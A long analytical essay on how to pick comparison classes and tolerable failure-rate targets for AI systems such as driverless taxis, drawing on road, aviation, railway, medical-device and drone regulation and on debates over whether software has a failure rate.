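In the table, the rate for human driving is 33 times the ISO limit, or 36 times if we use NHTSA's 2024 rate of 1.19 deaths. Someone could conclude that the car industry already holds its electronics to a standard 33 times stricter than human driving, and that a driverless taxi should meet that standard too.

The two numbers count different events. Most road deaths involve causes like speed, drink or inattention, which the hardware limit does not cover. A violation of a safety goal is something that happens inside the car, such as steering that moves by itself, and often nobody is hurt. The limit applies to each goal separately, so a car with 20 level D goals is allowed 20 violations per 100 million hours. If one violation in 50 killed someone, the car would cause 0.4 deaths per 100 million hours, about 80 times fewer than human driving.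 If every violation killed someone, the factor would be less than two. The ISO table gives no basis for choosing between these assumptions, and the arithmetic leaves out the taxi's most likely fault, which is misinterpreting sensor data while its hardware works properly.

This kind of mistake is easy to make with lists of limits from many industries. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk* (Zamalloa-Chion, 2025) puts limits for buildings, bridges, car electronics, aircraft and reactors on one logarithmic scale to show that most fields require very high reliability even when the stakes are far below human extinction. It keeps the original units, so some entries are per year, some per hour and some per rocket launch. The limit for the sudden, extensive collapse of an American house is about 1 in 1.4 million per year. Per hour, that is twelve times stricter than the aviation limit for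 a catastrophic failure condition. This doesn't show that houses are more dangerous than airliners or that society cares more about them, since a house is in use all year and each flight lasts a few hours.

### The Gain and Guard proposal

Families for Safe Streets is an American group founded by people whose relatives had been killed or seriously injured in traffic. In June 2026 it published *Safety First, Always*, a framework for driverless cars that borrows from two classes. Its "Gain & Guard Rule" applies to full-scale commercial deployment. The Gain part requires rates of death, injury and crashes at least ten times lower than for human drivers, averaged over all authorised operating domains and weighted by exposure. At the national rate for 2025, this would allow about 0.11 deaths per 100 million miles. The Guard part forbids any increase over human drivers' rates in any single domain.

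In Streetsblog USA's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives*, Marco Conner, the group's policy counsel, argues for using airlines as the comparison. He says judging driverless cars against human drivers is like judging a new seat belt by whether it works as well as no belt. He argues that flying became safe because of how governments regulate it. Regulators approve aircraft before they carry passengers, designers must provide backups, investigators are independent, and airlines must report incidents. Issues in Science and Technology's *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* adds that airlines share the serious hazards they find, and that institutions turn one operator's failure into mandatory changes for all. It credits a century of these practices for American airlines having no passenger deaths in 10 of the last 15 years.

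These are good arguments for copying aviation's institutions, but they give less support for using its failure rates. Conner says that flying is up to 1,000 times safer than driving per passenger-mile, whereas the ratio from the USAFacts figures is about 180. Much of the gap depends on which class of flight is counted. Of the deaths in American air travel between 2003 and 2023, 72% occurred on on-demand air taxis with ten seats or fewer and only 23% on scheduled flights. If scheduled flights had the same share of the 2023 deaths, they would be roughly 800 times safer than cars. A driverless taxi could arguably be compared with the air taxis, at least going by its name.

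The rule requires a tenfold improvement on the record of human drivers, not airlines. Conner calls this factor "a floor, not a ceiling", and it is to rise over time towards a hundred. Even a hundredfold improvement on 0.53 would leave a passenger at nearly twice the risk per mile of American air travel. The group takes its rate from cars and its way of regulating from aircraft. This is reasonable, because the class that suits setting a rate need not be the one that suits deciding how to regulate.

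The Guard part exists because a good average can hide poor performance in one domain. Suppose human drivers would have had 100 injury crashes over the mileage of a driverless taxi fleet, including four in one district on wet nights. The taxis have eight crashes, including six in that district on wet nights. The fleet easily passes the Gain part because it has far fewer crashes overall, but it fails the Guard part because it has more crashes than human drivers would have had in that district on wet nights.

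However, six crashes against an expected four are weak evidence, because taxis exactly as safe as human drivers would have six or more about one time in five. The rule makes this difficulty unavoidable, since its Guard part matters only where crash data are scarcest. A fleet that meets the tenfold average has at most a tenth of the total crashes that humans would have had, so it can be worse than humans only in domains that account for less than a tenth of the human crashes.

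Andrew Miller, who contributed to the framework and endorses it, makes a related criticism in Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer* (2026). He doubts that anyone could measure deaths within a single domain, and notes that this gets harder as the vehicles get safer. He wants regulators to judge each domain on more common events, including injuries, insurance claims and traffic violations that hurt nobody. He also wants states to agree in advance on how to divide up the domains and how much data each needs before its record counts. Miller thinks the industry leader, Waymo, already meets the tenfold standard, though the 82% reduction in injury crashes that he cites would make it five or six times safer.

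### The case for the human driver

The main reason to compare driverless taxis with human drivers is that someone who can't get a driverless taxi will often go by car anyway, with a human at the wheel. Americans drove about 3.3 trillion miles in 2025. If driverless taxis twice as safe as human drivers could replace them for 1% of those miles, deaths on those miles would fall from about 366 a year to 183. A regulator who kept the taxis off the road for five years, until they were ten times safer, would allow about 900 additional deaths in the meantime.

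In 2017, researchers at RAND, a policy institute, modelled whether to deploy self-driving cars when they are somewhat better than human drivers or wait until they are 75% or 90% better. According to Changing Lanes, they found that deploying earlier saves more lives over thirty years. Schneier on Security's *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes a neurosurgeon who reached a similar conclusion from medicine, where researchers stop a trial early if a treatment works so well that it would be unethical to keep giving patients a placebo.

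Public expectations and the law also support using this class. Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020) observe that the public's expectations of driverless cars come from experience with ordinary ones. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the safety of a "competent and careful" human driver. The more than 40,000 American road deaths in 2023 that Miller cites as an objection include those caused by drunk and reckless drivers, whom the Act's wording excludes. The Act's class is therefore safer than the average driver, but nobody keeps accident statistics for competent and careful drivers, so whoever applies the standard has to estimate their accident rate.

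In a Bloomberg column, Zipper (2026) questions the further claim that regulations that slow the deployment of self-driving taxis are in effect killing people. The claim assumes that the taxi rides replace car journeys, but some will replace train journeys. A taxi twice as safe as an ordinary car would have about 0.27 deaths per 100 million passenger-miles, compared with 0.19 for transit trains, so a passenger who switched from the subway would face about a 40% higher risk of death. Cheap taxis could also make people travel more. If taxis were twice as safe per mile but people rode three times as far, deaths would rise by half.

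To address the RAND argument, the framework allows less safe systems to operate in supervised pilots, with twofold and fourfold improvements as example thresholds. This saves some of the lives that would be lost by waiting, but the size of the pilots limits how many. Whether the full tenfold bar saves lives overall depends on how much it speeds up companies' improvements, which nobody has measured.

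Human drivers are the right class to compare with when deciding whether a driverless taxi would make things worse. They are less useful for deciding how much better the taxi should be. If a regulator could get a tenfold improvement at modest cost, the human failure rate would be no reason to settle for parity.

### From tolerated to acceptable

A target taken from an achieved rate also needs a reason to think that a risk people tolerate in one setting is acceptable in another. Chauncey Starr, who later proposed one of the reactor limits in the previous section, tried to give a general reason in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969). He assumed that society had found a roughly acceptable balance between the risks and benefits of familiar activities by trial and error, so he could infer from accident records what risks people accept. He measured risk in deaths per person-hour of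 exposure, and benefit by the money people spent on an activity or earned from it.

Starr found that people accepted risks about a thousand times greater from voluntary activities than from involuntary ones. He also found that the accepted risk rose with roughly the cube of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

Starr's first finding is hard to reconcile with pedestrian deaths. Riding in a car is voluntary and carries about 16 deaths per 100 million hours. Being near traffic as a pedestrian is largely involuntary, so people should accept at most a thousandth of that rate, or 0.016. About 7,000 American pedestrians die each year in a population of some 340 million. Averaged over every hour of everyone's year, that is about 0.24 deaths per 100 million hours, fifteen times the limit. Either Starr's pattern fails for pedestrians, or Americans live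 with a risk they have not accepted.

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues tested the second possibility in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978). They asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and say how safe each ought to be. The respondents generally thought current risks were too high. They saw little systematic relation between existing risks and benefits, which is evidence against the view that society has already balanced them. However, the risk levels they called acceptable were higher for activities with greater benefits.

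Acceptability also depended on more than voluntariness and benefit. The study asked about nine features of a risk, including how new it was, how much people could control it, whether it killed one person at a time or many, and how much people dreaded it. These features tend to occur together. Skiing is voluntary, familiar and under the skier's control, while living near a reactor is none of these, so a difference that Starr attributed to choice could come from any of them. His results also depended heavily on how one handled the data, as Harry Otway and Jerry Cohen found when they reworked it in 1975.

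A further objection to judging driverless taxis by the airline record is that the two put different people at risk. According to Boeing, about 4% of the people killed in commercial jet accidents since 1959 were outside the aircraft, while pedestrians and cyclists make up about a fifth of deaths on American roads. Airline passengers chose to buy a ticket and got a journey in return, but a cyclist hit by a driverless taxi gained nothing from its trip. The airline record is therefore evidence of the risk travellers accept for themselves, and a target for taxis also has to cover people who never agreed to the risk.

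Starr's defenders can fairly reply that the survey's respondents could ask for more safety without giving anything up, while people who buy cars and tickets give up money or time for the safety they get. A sample of 76 from one civic group is also a poor guide to a country's views. But behaviour reveals a preference only where people know the risk and have an alternative. Many Americans can't get to work without a car, so their driving to work is no evidence that they accept the national road death toll.

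The record of tolerated risks still has a narrower use. The more closely an old risk matches the new one in benefit, in who bears it and in how freely they chose it, the better the case for applying the tolerated level to the new risk. A taxi ride that replaces a car journey on the same street is a close match. If the taxi lowers the risk to passengers, pedestrians and cyclists alike, they all have reason to prefer it whether or not the old risk was acceptable, so the argument hardly depends on Starr. The Guard part of the American proposal comes close to requiring a lower risk for every group, but it compares places and driving conditions rather than groups of people, and a taxi could be safer in every district while being more dangerous to cyclists.

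### A procedure for choosing

The data do not determine which class to compare with, so whoever sets a target has to choose one and should do so in a way that others can check. The order of the steps in making that choice matters more than their details.

1. List the candidate classes before looking up any of their rates. For a taxi service in Phoenix, the list might contain Arizona drivers, all American drivers, transit trains, airlines and the first decades of the car.
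2. Write down the criteria, also before seeing the rates. Reasonable ones are whether the new system replaces the old one, whether the same people bear the risk, whether the failures are equally severe, whether the operating domains match, and whether the record is long enough to give a stable rate.
3. Look up the rates, convert them to one unit and report the target that each class would give, including the classes that did badly on the criteria.
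4. Choose, and explain the choice by the criteria from the second step. If the choice also includes a multiplier, such as ten times safer, give a separate reason for it.

The third step might produce the following for a fleet of 1,000 taxis that each drive 50,000 miles a year. The train and airline rows assume one passenger per taxi and leave out people in the street. The 1975 rate comes from The Journalist's Resource.

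| Class | Deaths per 100 million taxi miles | One death in the fleet every |
|---|---|---|
| American drivers, 1975 | 3.35 | 7 months |
| Arizona drivers, 2025 | 1.50 | 16 months |
| American drivers, 2025 | 1.10 | 22 months |
| Transit trains, per passenger-mile | 0.19 | 11 years |
| Ten times safer than Arizona drivers | 0.15 | 13 years |
| American air travel, per passenger-hour | 0.05 | 40 years |
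| American air travel, per passenger-mile | 0.003 | 670 years |

Arizona drivers best meet the criteria above. The taxis would replace many of their journeys, on the same roads and among the same pedestrians, and the state's estimated 1,161 road deaths in 2025 are enough for a stable rate. Critics will notice that this target is looser than the national one, and the table shows by how much. It also shows that the airline target changes seventeenfold depending on the unit, so "as safe as flying" does not define a target unless the unit is specified.

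### How the choice goes wrong

The most common mistake is to choose a class because its failure rate gives the target one already wants. A company that wants a loose target can choose Arizona's drivers, a campaigner who wants a strict one can choose airlines, and both can give respectable reasons afterwards. The same problem arises within a class, since "airline safety" could refer to groups of airlines with very different rates. IATA's members had 0.72 accidents of all kinds per million flights in 2025, while other airlines had 3.09. Over five years, the rate for African airlines was about fifty times the rate for North Asian airlines.

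Sometimes a rule about what to count determines the comparison class without anyone intending it. For 2025, Boeing's summary reports 67 deaths on board commercial jets, and IATA reports 394. IATA includes turboprops, but most of the difference comes from the crash of Air India flight 171, which killed 241 people on board. Boeing left it out because, when the summary went to press, an international working group had classified its cause as unknown or undetermined.

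A second fault is to compare only with designs that survived. The airliners in service today are the ones that airlines kept. Boeing groups together a dozen older types that no longer fly commercially, including the Comet, the Boeing 707 and Concorde. They lost 5.65 aircraft per million departures, against 1.05 for all types since 1959. These older types made about 7% of all departures but had 37% of the losses, and without them the overall rate falls to about 0.7. The newest designs look better still. Airbus' *Fatal Accidents* puts the latest generation of jets at 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights, compared with 0.09 for all generations together. Whole technologies are selected in the same way. Hydrogen airships are missing from the list of candidates because, unlike airliners, they never became safe enough to last.

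The third fault is to ignore the old technology's early safety record. Infoplease's *Fatalities by Transportation Mode, 1960–2012* lists 499 deaths on large American air carriers in 1960 and none in 2012, although Americans flew much more in 2012. Driving became about three times safer per mile between 1975 and 2010. A forecast for a new kind of vehicle should therefore draw on the early years of cars and aircraft, when designers were still learning how their machines failed. Those early records are a poor source for a target, though, because passengers now have safer options. Passengers in 1960 had no safer airline to choose, but someone offered a self-driving taxi today can take a train or a car with a human driver instead, and has no reason to accept the accident rate of a 1960 airliner just because the taxi is new.

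## Similarity tests that regulators already use

After choosing a class of systems to compare with, a developer has to check that the new system is similar enough for the comparison to hold. Regulators of railways, medical devices and drones have written rules for this check. The rules differ in what has to be similar, and therefore in how much of the existing systems' record a developer can rely on.

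### The railway reference system

In the European Union, a company planning a significant change to a railway has to follow the common safety method, a risk assessment procedure that Britain kept when it left the EU. The company (the "proposer") first lists the hazards. For each one, it can follow a recognised code of practice, compare the new system with a similar one already in service (a "reference system"), or estimate the risk explicitly. An independent assessor checks the work but cannot choose which of the three approaches the company uses.

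A successful comparison saves a lot of work because the regulation treats every risk that the reference system covers as acceptable. Nobody has to estimate how often the hazard will occur or decide what rate would be too high. The method only makes sense if the existing railway is safe, as van Veen (2014) notes in *Is it safe enough?* The European Railway Agency's *Collection of examples of risk assessments and of some possible tools* (2022) gives another reason to prefer comparison. Explicit estimates depend on experts' assumptions, which only years of operation can confirm, and overcautious assumptions lead to needlessly strict requirements.

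Jovicic (2009), in *Guide for the application of the CSM Regulation*, quotes the minimum conditions for a reference system:

1. It has proved acceptably safe in use, and it would still qualify for approval in the country making the change.
2. It has similar functions and interfaces to the new system.
3. It works under similar operational conditions.
4. It works under similar environmental conditions.

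The second half of the first condition rules out outdated comparisons, such as judging a new airliner by the accident rate of 1960. An old train control system with a good record no longer qualifies if newer technology has made better safety normal. The European Railway Agency therefore wants proposers to check that a reference system still qualifies each time they use it.

The last two conditions matter because a safety measure can work in one place and do harm in another. Stopping the train is a safe response to almost any fault on open track, but it may not be in a tunnel or on a bridge. A fault detector with an excellent record on a line without tunnels would therefore be a poor reference for a line with many of them.

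To show that a system has proved safe in use, the proposer needs to know how many unsafe failures it has had, how many units are in service and how many hours a day they run. Suppose 500 door controllers have each run 16 hours a day for five years, or 14.6 million hours in total, with two unsafe failures. That is one unsafe failure per 7.3 million hours, and the proposer can check that this is no worse than the rate engineers predicted when the controllers were approved.

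*Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation and Assessment* (2024), guidance from the British rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, says service history alone is unlikely to prove that the most critical systems are acceptably safe, because the failure rates required are so low. A new system of this kind must therefore also meet the old one's safety requirements. These include the same redundancy and engineering principles, and safety and quality processes that match the required safety integrity level. A new door controller that does the same job in the same trains would not qualify if it lacked the old controllers' backup circuit, however good their service record.

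If a new system differs from the reference system, the proposer can still use the comparison for the hazards that the reference system covers, after showing that the new system is at least as safe. If the proposer can't show that, it has to find additional safety measures, using a code of practice or an explicit risk estimate.

Suppose the new door controller keeps the old locks but receives its commands by radio instead of cable. A door could open because a lock wears out or because a radio message is corrupted. The guidance lets the proposer split a hazard with two independent causes into two hazards, so the old record can still cover worn locks while the radio link is analyzed separately. A system that is entirely new, or innovative in design, will usually need explicit estimates.

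### At least as good overall

French engineers use a looser comparison called *globalement au moins aussi bon*, or GAMAB, which means "at least as good overall". The European railway standard EN 50126 describes a version in which a new transport system's total risk must be no higher than that of any equivalent existing system. The designer may make one hazard worse if improvements elsewhere outweigh it.

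Suppose ten people died on an old metro line over several decades, eight after falling from a platform and two in other accidents. The proposer of a new line with doors along the platform edge might predict one death from a fall over the same period, three from people becoming trapped between the doors and the train, and two from other accidents. The new line passes GAMAB because the predicted total is six deaths rather than ten. Under the reference-system route, the old line could not serve as a reference for trapping because it had no platform doors, so the proposer would have to deal with that hazard separately.

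GAMAB suits AI systems in that it compares overall risk rather than each hazard separately. AI systems tend to fail in different ways from whatever they replace, so at least one hazard will nearly always be worse than before. A driverless taxi that prevents nine drunk-driving crashes and causes one crash of an unfamiliar kind seems like an improvement, and it would count as one under GAMAB.

But comparing totals requires estimating the total risk of both systems, including hazards that nobody has seen yet in the new one. It also allows lower risk for one group to offset higher risk for another. If the people trapped by the platform doors were mostly elderly, the new line could be safer overall but more dangerous for elderly passengers.

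### The railways' own one in a billion

European law provides numerical targets for electrical and electronic systems when a proposer estimates risk explicitly. If a function's failure could lead directly to a catastrophic accident, which typically affects many people and kills several, the proposer need not reduce the risk further once the failure rate is at most one per billion operating hours. For failures that could kill at least one person but typically affect very few, the limit is one per ten million operating hours.

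The first of these is the same as aviation's limit for one catastrophic failure condition. In its guide to the targets, the European Railway Agency (2022) bases them on the current safety levels of railways and on European methods of quantitative risk assessment, rather than on aviation's limit. It adds that these levels are similar to those of civil aviation.

The proposal came from the railway industry. In April 2007, Jens Braband, an engineer at Siemens, proposed a harmonised criterion that would maintain the existing level of safety and build on the industry's best practice (Braband (2007), *A proposal for common safety methods for risk assessment in European Railways*). By October, UNIFE, the association of European railway suppliers, had formally agreed to it, and *A Harmonised Risk Acceptance Criterion for Technical Systems in European Railways* (Braband, 2007) defended it with technical,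 economic and legal arguments and arguments from existing standards. The book chapter *Semi-Quantitative Risk Assessment of Technical Systems on European Railways* calls the criterion "similar to civil aviation", which does not imply that it was derived from aviation. The agency later adapted aviation's severity and frequency classes to railways in a draft by Kyriakopoulou (2017), *“Safety Critical Components” in railways*, but by then the target had been law for years.

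Even so, aviation probably influenced the railway figure, since both industries use one in a billion for accidents they call catastrophic. An AI developer should therefore be careful about citing them as two industries that arrived at the figure independently.

The targets also have a different purpose, since the agency set them mainly so that one country would accept equipment that another had already assessed. A country can normally require stricter targets for such equipment only through a national rule that it needs to maintain its existing safety level. The original regulation also let a proposer use a looser target within one country by showing that it would maintain that country's level of safety. The figure is therefore largely a limit on how much regulators can demand, and it is a mistake to quote it as the minimum that railways insist on.

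Jovicic explains that the target applies to the design and does not mean that equipment will perform that well in service.

Like the car industry's limits, the railway target applies to each function separately, with no total for the whole system. The European Railway Agency considers the railway too complex and varied for an overall criterion at present. The target is cautious in one respect, because the rules treat any failure that could credibly be catastrophic as catastrophic, even though not every such failure would cause an accident.

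The most important restriction for AI is that the targets cover only random hardware failures. Like the car industry's limits, they could apply to the computer that runs a train's vision system, but not to mistakes in what the system has learned. The railways control such systematic failures through the development process and do not assign them a rate.

### Medical devices and their predecessors

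The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most medium-risk medical devices by comparing each with an earlier device, called its predicate. Under this procedure, known as 510(k) after a section of the law, the maker must show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. If they use different technology, the maker must also show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and doesn't raise different questions of safety and effectiveness.

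This test allows AI devices to use predicates without AI. Suppose an older program marks suspicious spots on chest scans using rules that engineers wrote by hand, and a new one does the same with a neural network. Both help a radiologist find tumours, and the main question about either is how many tumours it misses and how many false alarms it raises. The maker can therefore argue that the network raises no different questions, and compare the two programs on a set of scans. A critic could reply that the network raises the question of whether it works at hospitals whose scanners and patients differ from those in its training data. The law leaves the FDA to decide whether that counts as a different question.

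A device cleared in this way can serve as the predicate for the next, which creates chains. Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger traced the chains behind AI devices in *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices and their 510(k) predicate networks* (2023). More than a third of the devices had an immediate predicate without AI, and in radiology the AI's task often changed along the chain. A program that measures an organ might therefore be linked through its predicates to one that only improved the image, and the earlier program's record would provide little evidence about measurement errors.

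Quality can also decline gradually when each new program is compared only with the one before it. Suppose a program finds 90% of tumours, and the reviewer accepts a successor as equivalent if it finds no more than two percentage points fewer. After five successors that each lose two points, the figure is 80%. A reviewer who compared the last program with the first would probably have refused it.

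The best-known failure of a chain involved the DePuy ASR XL, an artificial hip that its maker recalled in 2010 after too many patients had needed a second operation to replace it. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces the hip through 95 earlier devices over more than fifty years. Those devices included metal-on-metal hips that surgeons had abandoned decades earlier because so many failed.

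The railway conditions would have prevented this, because they require that a reference system has proved safe and could still be approved. American law has no such requirement for predicates. When Congress created the procedure in 1976, devices already on sale became eligible as predicates, although the FDA had never reviewed most of them for safety. A recalled device can still be a predicate unless the FDA has removed it from the market or a court has ruled against it. In draft guidance in 2023, the FDA recommended, but did not require, that makers choose predicates without design-related recalls.

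Recall evidence suggests that the choice of predicate matters. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia et al., 2023) found that devices whose predicates had been subject to the FDA's most serious class of recall were about six times as likely to have such a recall themselves. Some of this is probably due to the type of device, since a new infusion pump will have an older infusion pump as its predicate and pumps of all kinds are prone to recalls. The study therefore doesn't show that a different predicate would have made any particular device safer.

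*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and colleagues, 2025) counted 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 AI medical devices. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and wrong diagnoses or measurements were the most common cause. Early recalls would be expected if the comparison with a predicate missed faults that ordinary use quickly revealed. But nobody knows how many patients each device was used on, so the recalls can't be converted into a failure rate, and a prompt recall can also be a sign of a careful manufacturer.

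### Drones and the people underneath

Regulators compared small drones with crewed aircraft by the harm they cause, because a small drone and an airliner have too little in common to require similar functions or engineering. In *Determination and Evaluation of UAV Safety Objectives* (2006), Reece Clothier and Rodney Walker proposed that drones should be no more dangerous to people on the ground than crewed aircraft are. JARUS, a group of national aviation authorities that drafts common rules for drones, later took a similar approach in its Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), which sets a target of at most one death on the ground per million flight hours.

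An operator who knows how many people a crash would hit can convert the harm target into a limit on crashes. Suppose a falling drone sweeps 50 square metres and kills anyone in them. Over a town with 2,000 people per square kilometre, all outdoors, each crash would kill 0.1 people on average, so the drone may crash at most once in 100,000 hours. Over farmland with 20 people per square kilometre, the limit is once in 1,000 hours, so the same drone could be acceptable there but not over the town.

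What "no more dangerous than crewed aircraft" requires also depends on which aircraft are used for comparison. In the figures from the previous section, IATA's average is 198 deaths on board airliners per year, and Boeing found that about 4% of those killed in jet accidents were outside the aircraft. Together these imply roughly eight deaths on the ground a year. Over some 83 million flight hours, that is about one per ten million hours, so a drone limit based on airliners would be about ten times stricter than SORA's.

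The gap between classes is even wider for limits on system failures. For the simplest single-engine aeroplanes, FAA guidance allows each catastrophic failure condition to occur once in a million flight hours, a thousand times more often than on an airliner. The FAA used the same reasoning for both limits but with different inputs. Light aircraft had about one serious accident per 10,000 hours in poor visibility, a hundred times the airliner rate, and the FAA assumed ten catastrophic conditions instead of a hundred. The British military's *Regulatory Article 1230* follows the same reasoning. A drone maker who adopts "the crewed aviation standard" can therefore choose between limits that differ a thousandfold. The looser one is hard to justify for a drone, because the people most at risk are on the ground and, unlike those who board a light aircraft, did not choose to take the risk.

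A limit per flight hour also doesn't cap total deaths, which can rise with the number of hours flown. If drones flew 100 million hours a year and exactly met the SORA target, they would kill 100 people on the ground a year, about twelve times as many as airliners do.

The drone comparison does not require the machines to be similar, so it can only justify a limit. Drone operators still have to produce their own evidence that they meet it. A valid reference system for a railway must be almost identical to the proposed system, so its record both sets the standard and is evidence that the proposed system will meet it.

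### An AI system that advises train drivers

Many trains carry a driver-advisory system, which shows the driver a recommended speed to save energy and keep to the timetable. Suppose a British operator has used one on 400 trains for ten hours a day over five years, a total of 7.3 million hours. The system calculates the speed by fixed rules from the timetable, the gradients and the speed limits. The operator wants to replace it with a model trained on past journeys. The model would also use the live positions of other trains to predict whether the signals ahead will clear.

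Bad advice could contribute to a serious accident even though the driver remains in control and, on much of the network, a separate protection system can brake the train. The Office of Rail and Road's *Rail industry must maintain safety standards through reform, says ORR*, from July 2026, calls overspeeding one of the most significant risks on the railway and mentions incidents at junctions on the East Coast main line that came close to catastrophe.

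British rules on such a replacement may soon become clearer. The Office of Rail and Road's *Impact of ROGS*, on a 2025 review of the railway safety regulations, promises guidance by the end of 2026 on how existing legal duties apply to AI. The regulator had also planned to publish its safety expectations for AI by the end of September (*Regulator sets action plan for safe adoption of AI*). RSSB, the industry's safety and standards body, will review its guidance on the common safety method towards the end of the year, after an updated regulation comes out (*Guidance on the Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation and Assessment*, 2024). None of these announcements mentions new conditions for reference systems, so the table uses the existing ones.

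| Condition | Comparison of the two systems | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Old system has proved safe in use | 7.3 million hours, with two known cases of advice above the speed limit | Passes only if the trains logged bad advice automatically |
| Old system would still qualify for approval | No safer type has replaced it as normal practice | Passes |
| Similar functions | Both recommend a speed, but only the new one predicts signals | Fails for the predictions |
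| Similar interfaces | Same screen and same driver, but new data on other trains | Fails for the new data |
| Similar operational conditions | Same routes, trains and timetable | Passes |
| Similar environmental conditions | Same cabs, tunnels and weather | Passes |
| Same safety requirements as the old system | Engineers could trace and test every rule in the old system, but the model has no such rules | Fails |

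The first result depends on how the operator counted. A driver who sees an obviously wrong speed will ignore it and may never report it, so an operator that knows of two cases could have had two hundred. Automatic logs would give a reliable count, because the operator could compare every recommended speed with the limit at that location.

The passes on operational and environmental conditions are less reassuring than they look, because the same conditions may affect the two systems differently. If engineers impose a temporary limit of 20 miles an hour, the old system obeys it on any route as soon as someone enters it in the database. The model might follow such limits well on routes where they were common in its training data and badly where they were rare. The railway test was designed for equipment whose weaknesses engineers largely understood, so they could expect the same failures under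 the same conditions. For a learned component, matching the conditions does not establish that the old failure rate still applies.

The interface with the driver can also change while the screen stays the same. If the new advice is usually better, drivers may start to check it less before following it. The old record includes any mistakes drivers caught, and they may catch fewer of the model's.

So the operator can use the old system as a reference for some hazards, but not for the whole replacement. The hardware and display have not changed, so the old record still applies to the screen going blank or distracting the driver. To prevent advice above the speed limit, the operator could keep the old speed-limit database and add a fixed rule that blocks any speed higher than the limit. The part of the system that prevents this hazard would then work as it did before, and engineers could test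 it the same way. Adding the rule is probably easier than proving that the model never recommends a speed above the limit.

The rule would not help if the model wrongly predicts that a red signal will clear and recommends a speed that is legal but too fast to stop in time. The old system made no such predictions, so its record includes no comparable failures, and the operator needs an explicit risk estimate for this hazard. The operator cannot rely on the official one-in-a-billion target, which excludes systematic failures, but the figure can still show how much depends on the driver and the protection system.

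Suppose the driver fails to correct bad advice once in 100 times, and the protection system fails to stop the train once in 1,000. If those failures are independent, the model could give dangerous advice once in 10,000 hours and still cause an accident only once in a billion hours. If drivers grow to trust the advice and miss one mistake in ten, the model could give dangerous advice only once in 100,000 hours. At a signal without train protection, the limit would be once in ten million hours even with the more careful drivers, so the operator would do better to switch the predictions off there.

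## How AI failures differ from the failures behind the numbers

Aviation regulators do not judge software by the calculations behind the one-in-a-billion limit. JAA's *AMJ 25.1309 System Design and Analysis*, the older European guidance that derives the limit, explains that engineers cannot feasibly assess the number or kinds of errors that remain in a program after they have designed, developed and tested it, so the methods for calculating failure probabilities do not apply to it directly. A learned component is also software, so a developer who adopts one in a billion for an AI model is applying the limit to a kind of part that regulators excluded from those calculations.

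For software, regulators rely on careful development instead of a numerical limit on failures. JAA accepts an industry standard for airborne software, DO-178A, and sorts functions by what their failure would do. A function is critical if its failure could be catastrophic, essential if it would be major or hazardous, and non-essential if it would be minor. Today's engineers assign each function a development assurance level. According to *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, by Ganesh Pai of NASA's Ames Research Center, functions whose failure would do more harm get a higher level and a lower limit on the probability of hardware failure. A higher level requires more rigorous work to find and correct mistakes. Engineers then confirm that the developers did the work the level requires and that the hardware meets its limit, but they don't calculate a failure probability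 for the software.

Adopting only aviation's failure rate leaves out the rules that keep aircraft software safe, and those rules are hard to apply to AI. An engineer can trace a requirement such as "do not retract the landing gear on the ground" to particular lines of code and the tests that check them, but no line of a neural network corresponds to "recognise a runway sign". Pai considers the existing aviation guidelines inapplicable to parts that include machine learning, and in 2025 industry committees were still writing new ones.

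### Whether software can have a failure rate

The committees first had to settle whether a learned model has a failure rate. In *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, Pai (2023) told a mailing list of safety engineers that people were as divided over this as they had been over conventional software. EASA accepted failure rates for learned models in its draft guidance on machine learning. Pai thought this contradicted the agency's position that software has none.

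The argument against giving software a failure rate is that all software failures are systematic. On this view, a failure means the program contains a mistake, so there is no chance event for a probability to describe, and the sensible response is to find the mistake.

Bev Littlewood, who wrote *Software reliability and dependability* (2000) with Lorenzo Strigini, answers this argument in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*. He agrees that a program that has failed once will always fail again in exactly the same circumstances. But nobody knows when the program will next receive an input that makes it fail, so its failures arrive at random even though nothing inside the program is random.

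Pai's 2025 paper turns this idea into a formula. He counts every wrong response as a failure and writes P(x) for the probability that the model receives input x in use. The failure probability is then a sum:

P(failure) = Σ P(x), taken over every input x that the model handles wrongly

The formula assumes that the model has stopped learning and always gives the same response to the same input.

Suppose a parcel depot uses such a model to read addresses. The model reads printed labels and neat handwriting correctly, but misreads smudged labels and addresses in foreign formats.

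| Kind of address | Model's reading | Share of parcels in June | Share of parcels in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed label | Right | 90% | 70% |
| Neat handwriting | Right | 9.8% | 27% |
| Smudged label | Wrong | 0.1% | 1% |
| Foreign format | Wrong | 0.1% | 2% |
| **Failure rate** | | **0.2%** | **3%** |

The failure rate is fifteen times higher in December, although nobody has changed the model.

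Littlewood is right that the depot has a failure rate in June and can measure it, but his opponents are right that this rate depends on the depot's inputs as well as on the model. A relay's failure rate also varies with heat and load, but engineers know roughly how and can adjust for it. To adjust the model's rate for a different use, the depot would need to know which inputs the model handles wrongly, which JAA said nobody could find out for software. A failure rate for software therefore makes sense, but applying it to a different use is risky.

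As a partial remedy, Valiaveedu (2026), in *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems*, suggests recording a neural network's failures separately for each range of input. In June, the depot could have used such records to predict December's failure rate by combining the rate for each kind of address with the mix of addresses it expected at Christmas. But this works only for the kinds of input that someone thought to list. If a new customer starts printing labels in white ink, the depot has no failure rate for those labels.

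Bertrand Ricque, an engineer at Sagem, raised a different objection in reply to Littlewood. He pointed out that any single failure probability for a system with software merges several causes. The program may not do what its specification requires, the specification may have overlooked some inputs, or the hardware may have disrupted a correct program. The cause doesn't matter to a customer whose parcel goes astray, but it does matter when comparing the depot's failure rate with an older machine's, because the published figure for the older machine may cover only hardware faults.

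### Identical copies

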